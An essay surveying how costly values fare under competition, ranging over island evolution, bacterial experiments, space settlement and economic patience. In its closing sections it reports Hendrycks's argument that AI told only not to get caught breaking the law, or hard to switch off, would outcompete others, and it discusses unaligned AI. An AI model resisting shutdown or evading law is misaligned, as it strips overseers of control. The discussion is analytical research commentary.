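Many island birds have lost the ability to fly. Flight muscles take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and a bird with no predators on the ground has less need to take off. In 2016 Natalie Wright, David Steadman and Christopher Witt compared 366 populations of island birds that can still fly. On islands with fewer predators, the birds had smaller flight muscles and longer legs, as if they had evolved partway towards flightlessness. Tameness follows a similar pattern. A 2014 comparison of 66 lizard species by William Cooper and colleagues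 found that island lizards let people come closer before fleeing than mainland lizards did, and that those on more remote islands let people come closer still.

While these animals remain isolated, flightlessness and tameness save energy and time, so selection probably favours both traits on the island. They become harmful when predators arrive, and the change can be too sudden for selection to reverse them. Dutch sailors described the dodo, a flightless pigeon on Mauritius, in 1598, and the last widely accepted sighting was in 1662. Lyall's wren, a tiny flightless bird, once lived across New Zealand. People brought rats, which probably eliminated it from the main islands. It survived on one small island until cats arrived there in 1894, and was extinct within a few years. On Guam, a snake that arrived in cargo around 1950 eliminated most of the native forest birds, including the wild population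 of a flightless rail.

The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is closer to a competitor that is weaker everywhere. It disappeared from mainland Australia about 3,200 years ago, not long after people brought the dingo there. Dingoes never reached Tasmania, which rising seas had already separated from the mainland, and thylacines lived there until people wiped them out in the twentieth century. Isolation may therefore have let the species survive about 3,000 years longer. The dingo's role in the mainland extinction is uncertain, because the human population and climate there were changing at about the same time.

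Glacial refuges show that renewed contact need not end in replacement. During the last ice age, many European species survived only in the south, with separate populations in Spain, Italy and the Balkans. When the ice retreated, meadow grasshoppers from the Balkans spread across most of northern Europe but did not replace those in Spain. The two populations meet in the Pyrenees, where male offspring of mixed pairs are sterile. This acts as a barrier like the one Sachdeva analyses, since genes from one side rarely get far into the other. However, the ice did not specifically protect either population from competitors, and neither is known to be fitter overall, so the grasshoppers are better evidence that residents can be hard to displace than that a costly trait can survive contact.

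### Three strains of bacteria

Competitors can also coexist without any barrier between them if each interacts only with its neighbours. In 2002 the biologist Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues tested this with three strains of *E. coli* that beat one another in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. One strain made a poison, another was sensitive to it, and a third was resistant. The poisonous strain killed the sensitive one. The sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, because resistance interferes with taking up nutrients. The resistant strain outgrew the poisonous one, which had the burden of making the poison.

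Kerr's team grew the three strains together in shaken flasks and on the surface of plates. Every day they moved a sample to fresh food, using velvet on the plates to keep each patch in position. On the plates, all three strains remained abundant for the whole week, about 66 generations. Each strain's patches spread into those of one competitor and lost ground to those of the other. In the flasks, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. The poison reached sensitive bacteria everywhere, and once they were gone, no remaining strain could outcompete the resistant one.

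The flasks differed from the plates in more than mixing, so the team also mixed the strains on some plates by rotating the sample and pressing it down several times at each transfer. These plates gave much the same result as the flasks. The experiment was short, with three replicates per treatment, and the team stopped it because new resistant mutants were appearing. But in their computer simulations, local contact preserved all three strains for far longer.

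This balance can survive a little movement. *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007) models competitors that also move around. All three types survive in moving spiral patterns when mobility is below a critical level, but two die out above it.

The result depends on the circular ranking. If the resistant strain had beaten both of the others, local contact would only have slowed its advance, because it could have spread outward from every border. A costly value could survive in this way if its holders were vulnerable to one kind of rival and that rival was vulnerable to another, but not if its holders lost to every rival.

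### Human isolation

Assadi offers the Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, as a possible human case. The farmers who displaced hunter-gatherers elsewhere could not reach remote islands until they had suitable ships. He suggests that the sea in effect gave the islanders a strong defensive advantage.

The sea was probably not the islanders' only protection. Arab travellers knew of the Andamans by the ninth century, about a thousand years before the British founded a lasting settlement there in 1858, and the islanders had a reputation for attacking people who landed. For farmers, as for a new gene, arriving did not guarantee becoming established. The example also shows only that a way of life survived, not that it put the islanders at a disadvantage, since it may have suited the islands well. After 1858, disease devastated the Great Andamanese, one group of the islanders, who had numbered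 several thousand. The 1961 census counted 19. Most of these deaths had nothing to do with whether foraging can compete with farming.

The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, are a clearer case of a value. Their ancestors settled the islands around 1500, and Moriori tradition tells of a leader, Nunuku, who forbade killing. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand on a European ship, many with guns. The Moriori numbered about 1,700, but their council decided to keep Nunuku's law and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the rest, and only 101 were alive in 1862. Moriori descendants still honour the law.

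Even this example is ambiguous, because a ban on killing may have been an advantage while the Moriori were alone. On small islands with few people, a feud could have ruined everyone. The ban may have become a handicap only when outsiders arrived.

Isolation can also cause a small group to lose practices it would rather keep. Tasmania's people lived in isolation for roughly 10,000 years and probably numbered only a few thousand. Archaeologists have found that they stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that the population was too small to maintain difficult skills. Most learners fall a little short of their teachers, and a small group rarely produces an exceptional learner who makes up the loss. His critics reply that the Tasmanians may have had good reasons to change their tools and food. If Henrich is right, a value that is hard to teach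 could disappear from a small, isolated group even if no rival value competes with it, much as genetic drift removes rare genes.

### Defence in place of distance

A population has a defensive advantage when it takes much less to hold resources than to seize them. This has the same effect as isolation, because rivals that lack the resources to attack are no more of a threat than rivals out of reach. If each unit of resources spent on defence can hold off ten units of an attacker's, a population can devote half its resources to art, spend the rest on defence, and still be safe from a rival with up to five times its resources.

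If the rival keeps growing, this protection is only temporary. A rival that starts equal in size and grows 1% a year faster will be five times as large after about 160 years. Defence protects a costly value permanently only if something limits the attacker's growth or the defender's advantage also grows.

Some writers expect defence to win in space, mainly because of the great distances. An attacker has to carry its forces across light years, while whoever holds a star can use all its energy and matter for defence. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) describes the difficulties of settling distant galaxies, which an invading fleet would also face. A fast ship needs enormous energy to launch, risks colliding with dust, and has to slow down when it arrives. One reader who disagreed with Carlsmith about this put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%.

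These difficulties are smaller for an attacker who wants only to destroy. A weapon does not have to slow down, and one kilogram moving at a tenth of the speed of light has as much energy as about 100,000 tonnes of TNT. The largest structures for collecting starlight might be unable to dodge such a weapon. Defenders could also have little warning. If a civilisation 1,000 light years away begins expanding at half the speed of light, observers see it start 1,000 years before it reaches them, but at 99% of the speed of light they have only ten years. Ord adds that an expanding civilisation could stay invisible by delaying any activity detectable from a distance.

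People often tell the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that they are confident defence will win in space, and their confidence surprises him. He warns that if they are wrong, peaceful civilisations may have to join an arms race against rivals who like building weapons and so have no reason to agree to stop. Assadi also calls the long-run balance between attack and defence unclear. He adds that even if defence eventually wins, people may have to give up consumption now for security in the distant future, and may be unwilling to. He credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem returns whenever a civilisation meets one from another planet.

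These doubts are reasonable, since nobody has fought a war between stars and the weapons for one do not exist. Distance helps defenders, but how much depends on technology that nobody can yet compare.

### Galaxies that lose contact

The expansion of the universe could eventually isolate competitors in a way that no technology can overcome. Gravity holds the galaxies within a group together, but the space between groups expands. In the standard model of cosmology, a constant density of dark energy accelerates this expansion, and the distances between groups eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves one group late enough can never reach another, and nothing travels faster than light.

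Ord calculates that our group of 55 galaxies will lose contact with all the others in about 150 billion years. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, cite an estimate of about 120 billion years for typical clusters. If ships can reach only 2% of the speed of light, the isolation begins sooner, in about 80 billion years.

Each group would then be safe from outside attack, and a disaster in one could no longer spread to another. Ord suggests that this might allow every settlement "much more liberty in how it is run." Settlements could also last a very long time, because the smallest stars burn for trillions of years. But isolation would also protect a cruel settlement from anyone who wanted to stop it.

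For the expansion of space to protect a costly value by isolating competitors, the value would first have to survive until then. If competition continued for 150 billion years, a disadvantage of only one part in 33 billion per year would reduce a value's share of the total from half to 1%. Settled borders and strong defences could stop this decline much earlier, and expansion would then add little protection. Ord estimates that delaying departure by a million years would put only about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but a rival who leaves sooner could take far more.

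The separation of galaxy groups would not end competition within each group. Our own group would still contain an enormous number of stars and possibly many civilisations, all within reach of one another, and a new rival could arise there at any time.

The calculation also assumes that dark energy stays constant. According to Ord, the conclusions would be roughly the same if dark energy changed but kept accelerating the expansion of the universe. If the acceleration stopped for good, distant galaxies could remain reachable. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that three years of data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument suggest that dark energy is weakening. The researchers put the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but the cosmologist George Efstathiou thinks their interpretation is wrong. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026),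 the final results of another survey also do not quite fit the standard model of cosmology. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the expansion is still accelerating, but this does not show whether it always will.

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) fits a simple model of changing dark energy to the data and finds a 93.8% probability that the universe's expansion will eventually reverse. That figure holds only if the model and its starting assumptions are right, so it is not the overall probability that the universe will collapse. A collapse would bring separated groups of galaxies back within reach of one another, or might begin before they lost contact.

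## Competing for resources while keeping one's final goals

A competitor can keep a costly value, even without protection from its rivals, if it delays acting on that value. An agent's final goals are what it wants for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are what it wants only as a means. Agents with very different final goals will mostly want money, territory and security first, because these help them get more of whatever they want later. A patient agent can therefore do whatever wins now and devote resources to its values once the contest is over. Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot favour either of two competitors that behave identically until then.

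### Saving first and spending later

Two investors start with $1 million each and earn 5% a year. The first reinvests all his earnings, while the second spends one percentage point of her return each year on something she values, so her fortune grows at 4%. After about 72 years, she has $17 million, half of his $34 million. If she postpones the spending instead, she keeps pace with him. In year 72 she could then spend nearly $17 million at once and have as much left as if she had spent some every year, which would have let her spend only about $4 million in total.

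Some values have to be acted on now. A person who wants to feed those who are hungry today cannot do it in 72 years, and a person who values honesty cannot put off being honest.

Waiting also doesn't end the contest. If she starts giving in year 200 and he goes on reinvesting, her wealth relative to his will have halved by about year 272. Her values are safe only if a time comes when falling behind no longer matters, perhaps because nothing is left to acquire and she can defend what she has. Otherwise she always has the same reason to wait another year, and if she never starts giving, she has the same effect on the world as a miser.

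Her goals also have to survive the wait. If the trustees of her fortune have a 1% chance each year of abandoning its purpose, the chance that they still honour it after 72 years is a little under half. On average, this risk loses her about as much as spending 1% a year would. Precautions also cost money. If lawyers and inspectors take half a percentage point a year, her relative wealth halves in about 145 years.

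### What markets select for

Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that society would eventually divide into patient households that own all the capital and impatient ones that own none. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) showed that this division is a steady state in an economy where nobody can borrow. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that in Ramsey's own version of the model, the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. The impatient households still live on their wages, so their values can last as long as someone pays for their labour.

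Lawrence Blume and David Easley added uncertainty. In the main example of *The Market Organism* (2006), one of two events happens each period, and traders buy assets that pay out if a particular event occurs. Each trader has a discount factor, β, which is the weight she gives to satisfaction next period compared with satisfaction now. She consumes a share 1 − β of her wealth and divides the rest between the assets according to how likely she thinks each event is. Her prospects depend on

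survival index = ln β − I,

where I measures the error in her beliefs. If an event has a true probability p and she thinks the probability is q, then

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is zero when she is right and positive otherwise. A trader with a lower index than someone else eventually has almost nothing to consume. The table compares three traders betting on an event with a true probability of 50%.

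| Share of wealth consumed each period | Believed probability of the event | Survival index |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | −0.051 |
| 5% | 60% | −0.072 |
| 2% | 60% | −0.041 |

The second trader's wealth halves relative to the first's about every 34 periods because of her mistake. The third makes the same mistake but saves so much that she eventually owns nearly everything.

The formula does not include what the traders enjoy. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove a more general version. If no change could make one person better off without making another worse off, then only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. This is probably the closest economics comes to showing that selection does not depend on final goals. But the model has a single consumption good, so a trader who builds temples and one who buys yachts both count simply as consumers,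 and both lose to someone who consumes less. An investor who never consumed anything and had accurate beliefs would have an index of zero, higher than any in the table.

Selection in these models does work against one kind of final goal, wanting things soon. It is also less reliable in more realistic markets, because the result requires complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event, and a total supply of goods that does not grow too fast. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, what traders want can affect whether they survive. Coury and a co-author found that a range of beliefs can survive in such markets, including some that never converge on the truth. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people can hold capital indefinitely in an economy that newcomers keep joining with no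 wealth. Patience is an advantage in all this work, but the most patient people do not always end up with all the wealth.

### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman applied the idea of deferred spending to the settlement of space. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at about the same time from neighbouring places in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and turn to welfare only after reaching the most distant galaxies within range.

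The Eudaimonians have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, and Shulman estimated how much these would slow them down. The fastest way to spread is probably with self-replicating probes, which land, build copies of themselves and launch them. A probe needs an artificial intelligence, star charts and a vast technical library, so instructions to create happy lives later might add only a billionth to its data. The data would be a small part of its mass, next to fuel, shielding and factories. Shulman concluded that the instructions might reduce the probe's speed by a trillionth. Over ten billion light years at close to the speed of light, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind and arrive about four days late. Differences in the spacing of stars and collisions with dust would affect their arrival time far more.

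Expanding a trillionth slower than the Locusts would not matter to the Eudaimonians, because the expansion of space leaves only galaxies within a few billion light years in reach. In an endless universe without that limit, it would matter. If the civilisations started 10 light years apart, the Locusts would lead by that distance after 10 trillion light years, and they could eventually surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything beyond.

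Shulman's argument also depends on the probes keeping their goals through many rounds of copying, which he thought error-correcting codes could ensure, and on whoever reaches a star system first being able to hold it. Even if everything works, deferral preserves only the Eudaimonians' share of the universe and gives them no way to recover the half that the Locusts take.

A commenter asked who would pay to build probes that create happiness, since the builders would not personally benefit. Shulman answered that the first launches would require mobilising huge resources, and that few people would rally around a plan to create Locusts. Probes that later did something their builders valued would attract more support. This is reasonable for deliberate launches, but Locusts could also arise by accident, or from a small faction once launches needed few resources.

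### Burning the cosmic commons

Shulman was partly answering a worry that Robin Hanson raised in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In Hanson's model, colonists send seeds from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty oases, so the first seed to land keeps what it finds. Colonists differ in what they value, and the process goes on long enough for selection to determine which colonists are at the front.

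The front moves at the highest speed the colonists can sustain. If an average of two seeds from each oasis survived to found new colonies, some colonists could launch earlier or send their seeds further. They would lose more seeds but still maintain their numbers, and their descendants would become the new front. This continues until an average of only one seed from each oasis survives, however many the colony launches.

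Colonists at the front would use up almost anything for a faster or tougher seed. If a constant proportion of seeds is lost per light year, the number needed for one to survive grows exponentially with distance. Halving the rate of loss reduces that number to its square root, so a million tough seeds are enough where a trillion ordinary ones would be needed. A colony that needed a trillion ordinary seeds would be willing to use up to a million times as many resources on each tough one. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves behind ash, slow-burning trunks and the occasional untouched sapling.

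Shulman agreed that the Eudaimonians would also have to burn resources as long as doing so gained them noticeably more territory. But the reason to do so weakens as the reachable universe fills up. A colony at the last available galaxy gains nothing by burning that galaxy's resources, and colonies slightly further back gain little. Hanson said this could work if the Eudaimonians controlled a large part of the front at the start, but it would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

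Hanson had already described a weaker form of deferral in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008). A lineage can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny share of resources at oases far behind the front. A few colonists stay at each of these oases, develop it and resettle its abandoned neighbours. Since Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can repel invaders, these settlers determine what most of the colonised universe is like for a long time. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving them behind, so their way of life could be almost anything. Hanson claims only a 5% or greater chance that his assumptions fit even 5% of our descendants. If they do, a value that gets a tiny share of resources during the race could end up shaping most of the settled volume.

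The effect of a competitive advantage also depends on the number of generations. Suppose that seeds travel 1,000 light years at a time and that one strategy produces one more surviving seed per million in each generation. Over ten billion light years, or ten million generations, that advantage multiplies the strategy's odds by about 22,000. According to *Relativistic Colonization*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and that each probe's copies could then settle the stars around it. With so few generations, the same advantage would have almost no effect. *Space races* contrasts this plan with Hanson's model, but concedes that the plan is not the fastest way to expand, so competition within a civilisation might lead to a different strategy.

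### Patience and self-interest

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano generalises the argument and rejects the common belief that evolution favours selfishness. If he wants to fill the universe with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with copies of himself, Christiano will gather resources too, or join others to stop the rival, rather than start by making people happy while the rival expands unchecked.

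History does not look like this, and Christiano gives two reasons. First, animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal and instead rely on inborn desires such as hunger. Human organisations have a similar difficulty, since those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to expand without compromising their values. Second, people cannot reliably pass on their goals. Children form their own values, and a foundation has to hire from the general population, whose values gradually replace the founder's.

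Christiano thinks that machines able to plan far ahead and to control their successors' goals could remove both obstacles. Selection would then favour patience. Patient investors would accumulate more wealth, and people who cared about government a hundred years from now would use their influence to shape it rather than to win today's disputes. Preferences about one's own life in the near future would lose influence. Christiano expects the long-term preferences that remain to be mostly altruistic, though he admits that his evidence comes largely from academics and intellectuals. Long-term preferences can also be selfish, such as a dictator's wish for statues of himself to stand for a million years.

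In the comments on *Why might the future be good?*, Wei Dai objected that the first planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other kinds of mind or organisation. Christiano thought that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run unless it first won an irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. He conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the probability that people would manage the transition between 50% and 90%.

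Hanson agrees that our descendants will take a longer view, but he thinks this will leave them less free. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, he points out that someone who cares only about the next 24 hours can make art and fall in love, as long as she avoids immediate dangers like falling off a cliff. Someone planning for the next decade has to work, eat and keep her friends. A firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably last the year but may not last decades. So a patient agent may keep its final goals and still spend nearly all its time and resources on competition.

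### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano later turned the argument into an explicit premise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a mathematical argument about games. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself. Christiano's version concerns unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Money and territory are flexible because their owner can decide later what to use them for.

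More generally, the strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, so they have no inherent disadvantage. If these agents start with 10% of the world's resources, they should end with about 10% of the influence, so the assumption does not imply that good values win.

Wei Dai thought the assumption was really a goal to work towards. People make mistakes about what they want, and they cannot copy a strategy they do not understand. An AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes might therefore lose to one that plans without that limit. Christiano replied that by short-term wishes he meant instructions such as "earn money and keep me in control of it", not detailed orders about which business to start. He added that the assumption could also fail if people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the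 time.

Another objection is that an agent with a fixed final goal has to control its successors, which slows it down. An essay on whether values and competition will "decouple" gives at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. An agent with a fixed goal has to check that every copy, heir or new design shares that goal before handing over power. An agent that is happy for any rough descendant to flourish can skip most of these checks and try new designs sooner. The essay compares the second agent to countries whose colonies broke away but spread the parent country's influence widely. It also notes that the most powerful societies today are not those that suppress dissent most strictly.

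Too little checking is also a handicap, because an agent whose successors share nothing with it has not really spread. According to the essay, selection should therefore favour an intermediate amount of stability, probably less where unclaimed resources are plentiful and speed is an advantage. This is speculative, as the author says, but Shulman's estimate of a trillionth covers only carrying the instructions, and an agent may also have to slow down to make sure that its successors will follow them.

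### Where copying fails

Carlsmith gave the fullest list of objections in a talk in San Francisco in July 2025. He began by separating three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they value. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with AI. That alone would not make human values uncompetitive, because people could own or direct the machines that do the work.

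He also separates races that hurt everyone from contests in which one side has an inherent disadvantage, and he thinks "Meditations on Moloch" does not distinguish them clearly enough. If the Eudaimonians' rival wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, and both sides burn galaxies to travel faster, both end up with less to use, so they have a reason to agree to slow down. Locusts have no such reason, because they want to burn resources.

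Copying the Locusts can also be self-defeating. Suppose that burning 90% of each galaxy lets a civilisation reach the next one slightly sooner, and that whoever arrives first keeps it. If the Eudaimonians do the same, they hold half the galaxies but only a twentieth of the original resources. If they refuse, they may lose nearly every galaxy they have not already reached. Shulman's answer that the burning stops near the end helps only if most galaxies are still intact by then. Carlsmith does not claim to know how much speed a civilisation can gain by burning resources, which depends on physics.

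Moral constraints are another disadvantage that an agent cannot postpone. If honesty reduces an investor's annual return from 5% to 4.9%, her wealth halves relative to a dishonest rival's in about 730 years, and she cannot copy the rival without giving up the value. The constraints that matter here are those she would keep even when breaking them was more profitable. Where honesty raises her return by earning trust, it isn't costly.

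Good agents may also have dependants to protect, such as the frail biological humans in Carlsmith's example. Keeping them alive would take few resources, since ten billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need about one four-trillionth of the Sun's output. Protecting them could be much harder, because an enemy can threaten them with weapons that would not harm a machine.

The winning strategy may be harmful. If the most productive workforce is one that suffers, or the strongest state is a tyranny, an agent that objects to suffering or tyranny must either accept the harm or fall behind. Carlsmith thinks we can learn little about all the political systems that might be possible from a century in which liberal societies have competed well, though people sometimes cite that record in reply to this concern. He adds that agents may move faster if they do not stop to consider whether they are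 causing harm, and that some values may be easier to persuade people of.

Means can also turn into ends. An agent that saves only in order to give must keep resisting the temptation to give early and repeatedly reassess whether saving is still worthwhile. An agent that loves saving for its own sake avoids both problems. Carlsmith therefore expects some selection pressure towards valuing power and growth for their own sake. This could happen within a single organisation if it keeps promoting the people who are best at expanding it, until its leaders no longer remember why it set out to expand.

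One questioner pointed out that many of these disadvantages could also fall on bad agents. A cruel civilisation might have rules it refuses to break or weak members it wants to protect. Carlsmith agreed that he was free to pick whichever rival made the strategy-stealing assumption fail, and called this "a little cheat-sy". The claim that no possible set of values has an advantage over one's own is very strong and almost certainly false. Whether this matters depends on which rivals arise. Locusts may never appear, and people who can foresee them may be able to prevent them.

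### How much Locusts might take

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require restraining competition, at least from Locusts. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the danger was smaller. He was the reader who put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and from this he estimated that leaving Locusts entirely unrestrained would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. He accepted that serious precautions would be necessary if defence turned out to be weak, or while its strength was unknown.

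Greenblatt's estimate treats nearly all of the future as lost if attackers have the advantage and nearly all of it as safe if defenders do. But a defensive advantage protects whatever each side reaches first, including the Locusts' share. If the Locusts began as equals, as in Shulman's race, they would take half the universe without attacking anyone, so the estimate makes most sense if they start late or with few resources.

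It also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Greenblatt treated this as a separate problem because nobody gains resources from it, and guessed a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could cause it. An agent would not need to win any territory to cause vacuum decay, and good defences around other people's stars would not stop it.

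## Whether agents that redesign themselves would remove the slack

The Eudaimonians in Shulman's race keep their values because somebody designed their probes to keep them. Slack in nature and in markets is usually less deliberate, and a costly value survives because no rival without it has appeared yet, or because one appeared and failed through bad luck. An agent that could redesign itself could look for whatever slowed it down and remove it, without waiting for luck. If most competitors did this, costly values might disappear far sooner than population genetics suggests. They might instead become permanent, since an agent able to edit its values may also be able to protect them.

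### Blind variation and deliberate redesign

Mutation changes designs at random, and few of the changes help. When Couce and colleagues disrupted genes in Lenski's ancestral bacteria, fewer than 1% of the disruptions clearly raised fitness. A designer who understands a system can propose changes that have a good chance of working, and can make several at once. These better variants reduce slack, especially where a value is hard to separate from something useful. Lewens's running animal keeps its awkward long forelimbs until a mutation shortens them alone, whereas an engineer would specify short ones. A firm that keeps its mission because it cannot change its pay, hiring and management one at a time could change all three together.

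Shorter generations also reduce slack, because the effect of selection depends on how many generations pass, not how many years. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that several generations of AI could fit into a few minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. The table shows how long a costly value would take to fall from half of a population to 1%.

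| Cost per generation | Generations of 25 years | Generations of one day | Generations of one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,000 years | 15 months | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 115,000 years | 13 years | 3 days |
| one in a million | 115 million years | 12,600 years | 9 years |

The last column is an extreme case. A generation counts only if competition has had time to separate winners from losers, and customers, courts and wars take longer than a minute to do that. Software that competes for a yearly contract has a generation of about a year, however quickly it can rewrite itself.

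The number of copies matters because drift can prevent selection from removing traits with small disadvantages. With a billion independent competitors, this would happen only for disadvantages below about one in two billion. But if an owner runs a million copies of one program and replaces them all at once, the copies behave like a single competitor. An industry that relies on ten such programs could have an effective population size of about ten, and a trait with a disadvantage of several per cent might then survive by luck.

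Copies also make large tests easier to run. Suppose two versions of a program each succeed at about half their tasks. A developer needs roughly 40,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, and about 4 million to detect a tenth of a point. A million copies of each version could complete those 4 million trials by doing four tasks each. More copies therefore reduce slack if developers test them separately, but may not if everyone runs the same few programs.

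More accurate copying mostly increases slack. Selection cannot remove a value from a lineage in which every copy holds it, and evolution needs copying that is good but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich write in *The Selfish Machine?* that the machinery that copies DNA makes about one error in 100,000 letters before proofreading and repair, which cut the rate at least a hundredfold. Computers can check a copy against the original and discard it if a single digit differs. Such checks protect a value from variants that arise within its own lineage, but not from a rival lineage that never held it. Accurate copying also helps the rival keep every improvement it finds.

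Foresight reduces slack for values that no designer cares about, because a planner can accept a loss now for a gain later and so cross a fitness valley that would trap an evolving population. It increases slack for values that designers want to keep, because a planner can notice that such a value is about to disappear and decide to prevent it.

### Traits that answer to constraints

The writer Kaj Sotala made the pessimistic case in *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012). He argues that organisms adapt to the constraints of their surroundings, and that many traits people treasure, such as storytelling, friendship and being a distinct individual, suit constraints on human bodies and minds. When technology removes a constraint, he says, the trait suited to it becomes a burden, and whoever drops the trait gains an edge. He warns that if one person doesn't drop it, "someone else will."

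His model is an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman reported in 1967. Spiegelman put the RNA of a virus in a container with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to fresh supplies. The RNA no longer had to infect anything or build a protein coat, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. Sotala says the RNA shrank from 4,500 units to 220 in 74 generations. Spiegelman himself reported a smaller loss, 83% of the RNA after 74 transfers, but the strands did lose almost everything that did not help them multiply.

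Sotala lists several constraints that technology might remove from people.

- **Separate brains.** If people could link their brains directly, merged groups might coordinate better than any set of individuals, and distinct persons would disappear.
- **Doing one's own thinking.** In a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, people hand over arithmetic, then language, then decisions to programs that have no experiences, until nothing conscious remains.
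- **Slow reproduction.** If employers could copy minds, the most productive workers would multiply fastest. Bostrom fears a world of drudgery devoted to "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".
- **Fixed desires.** People who could edit their desires might make themselves permanently satisfied and stop doing anything else.

Fixed desires fit the argument less well than the others. A person who is blissfully content and does nothing competes poorly, so competition would work against this change.

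Spiegelman's RNA could also discard so much only because the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it. A competitor that has to find its own food or customers needs far more equipment. Lenski's bacteria lost only 1% to 2% of their DNA in 50,000 generations, even in a very simple environment. Spiegelman's experiment shows what happens when nearly every constraint disappears at once, and real technology may never remove that many.

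Sotala's warning about "someone else" is harder to dismiss. Suppose one person in a billion agrees to become a stripped-down worker, and this worker's copies double every year relative to everyone else. After 30 years, they would make up half the population. Even if nearly everyone else refused, they would delay this outcome very little unless they also prevented the copying. One reader replied that human development has so far gone the other way, which is true, but people have not yet been able to copy minds.

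### Minds edited for work

Assadi describes a more specific version, in which digital minds become the world's main inhabitants and make most of its decisions. The minds could edit themselves, or their owners could edit them, to concentrate better, care more about their jobs, enjoy work more or be more afraid of doing badly. They might lose whatever did not help them work, as whales lost their feet once they had no use for them. In an extreme case Assadi takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness brings no economic advantage.

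Deliberate choice could remove slack much faster than differences in growth would. Suppose half the minds in a population spend a tenth of their time on play and the rest only work. If each kind multiplies each month in proportion to the work it does, the playful kind falls to 1% of the population in 44 months. But a customer who can compare the two kinds may stop using the playful kind in the first month.

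Competition may still leave some design choices open. If a joyful mind and a frightened one do equally good work, competition favours neither, and a designer who cares about their welfare can choose joy without losing anything. If fear makes a mind even slightly more productive, choosing joy means giving up some productivity. Nobody knows yet whether fear has this effect, and the future experience of a great many minds could depend on it.

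Competition could also change what the decision-makers want. Assadi points out that people may later get a chance to stop competing and choose their future. By then, competition may already have shaped the values of the people or minds who choose, so a free choice would not restore what their predecessors cared about.

### Whether selection would make AI selfish

Hendrycks expects selection among AI systems to favour selfish ones. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970: competitors vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI meets all three because companies adapt systems to different uses, build new versions from old ones, and drop those that perform badly. Systems don't have to reproduce for this to work, because designs can spread by imitation. Microsoft, for example, eventually replaced its browser,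 Internet Explorer, with one that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another only tells its AI not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the second AI to do better and spread, because it has every option the first has and more. An AI that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build AI that cares about people, because others will build AI that doesn't.

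He thinks competition has already removed one costly value, transparency, from the industry. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its makers could read. Developers then turned to systems that learn for themselves because these perform much better, even though their workings are much harder to understand.

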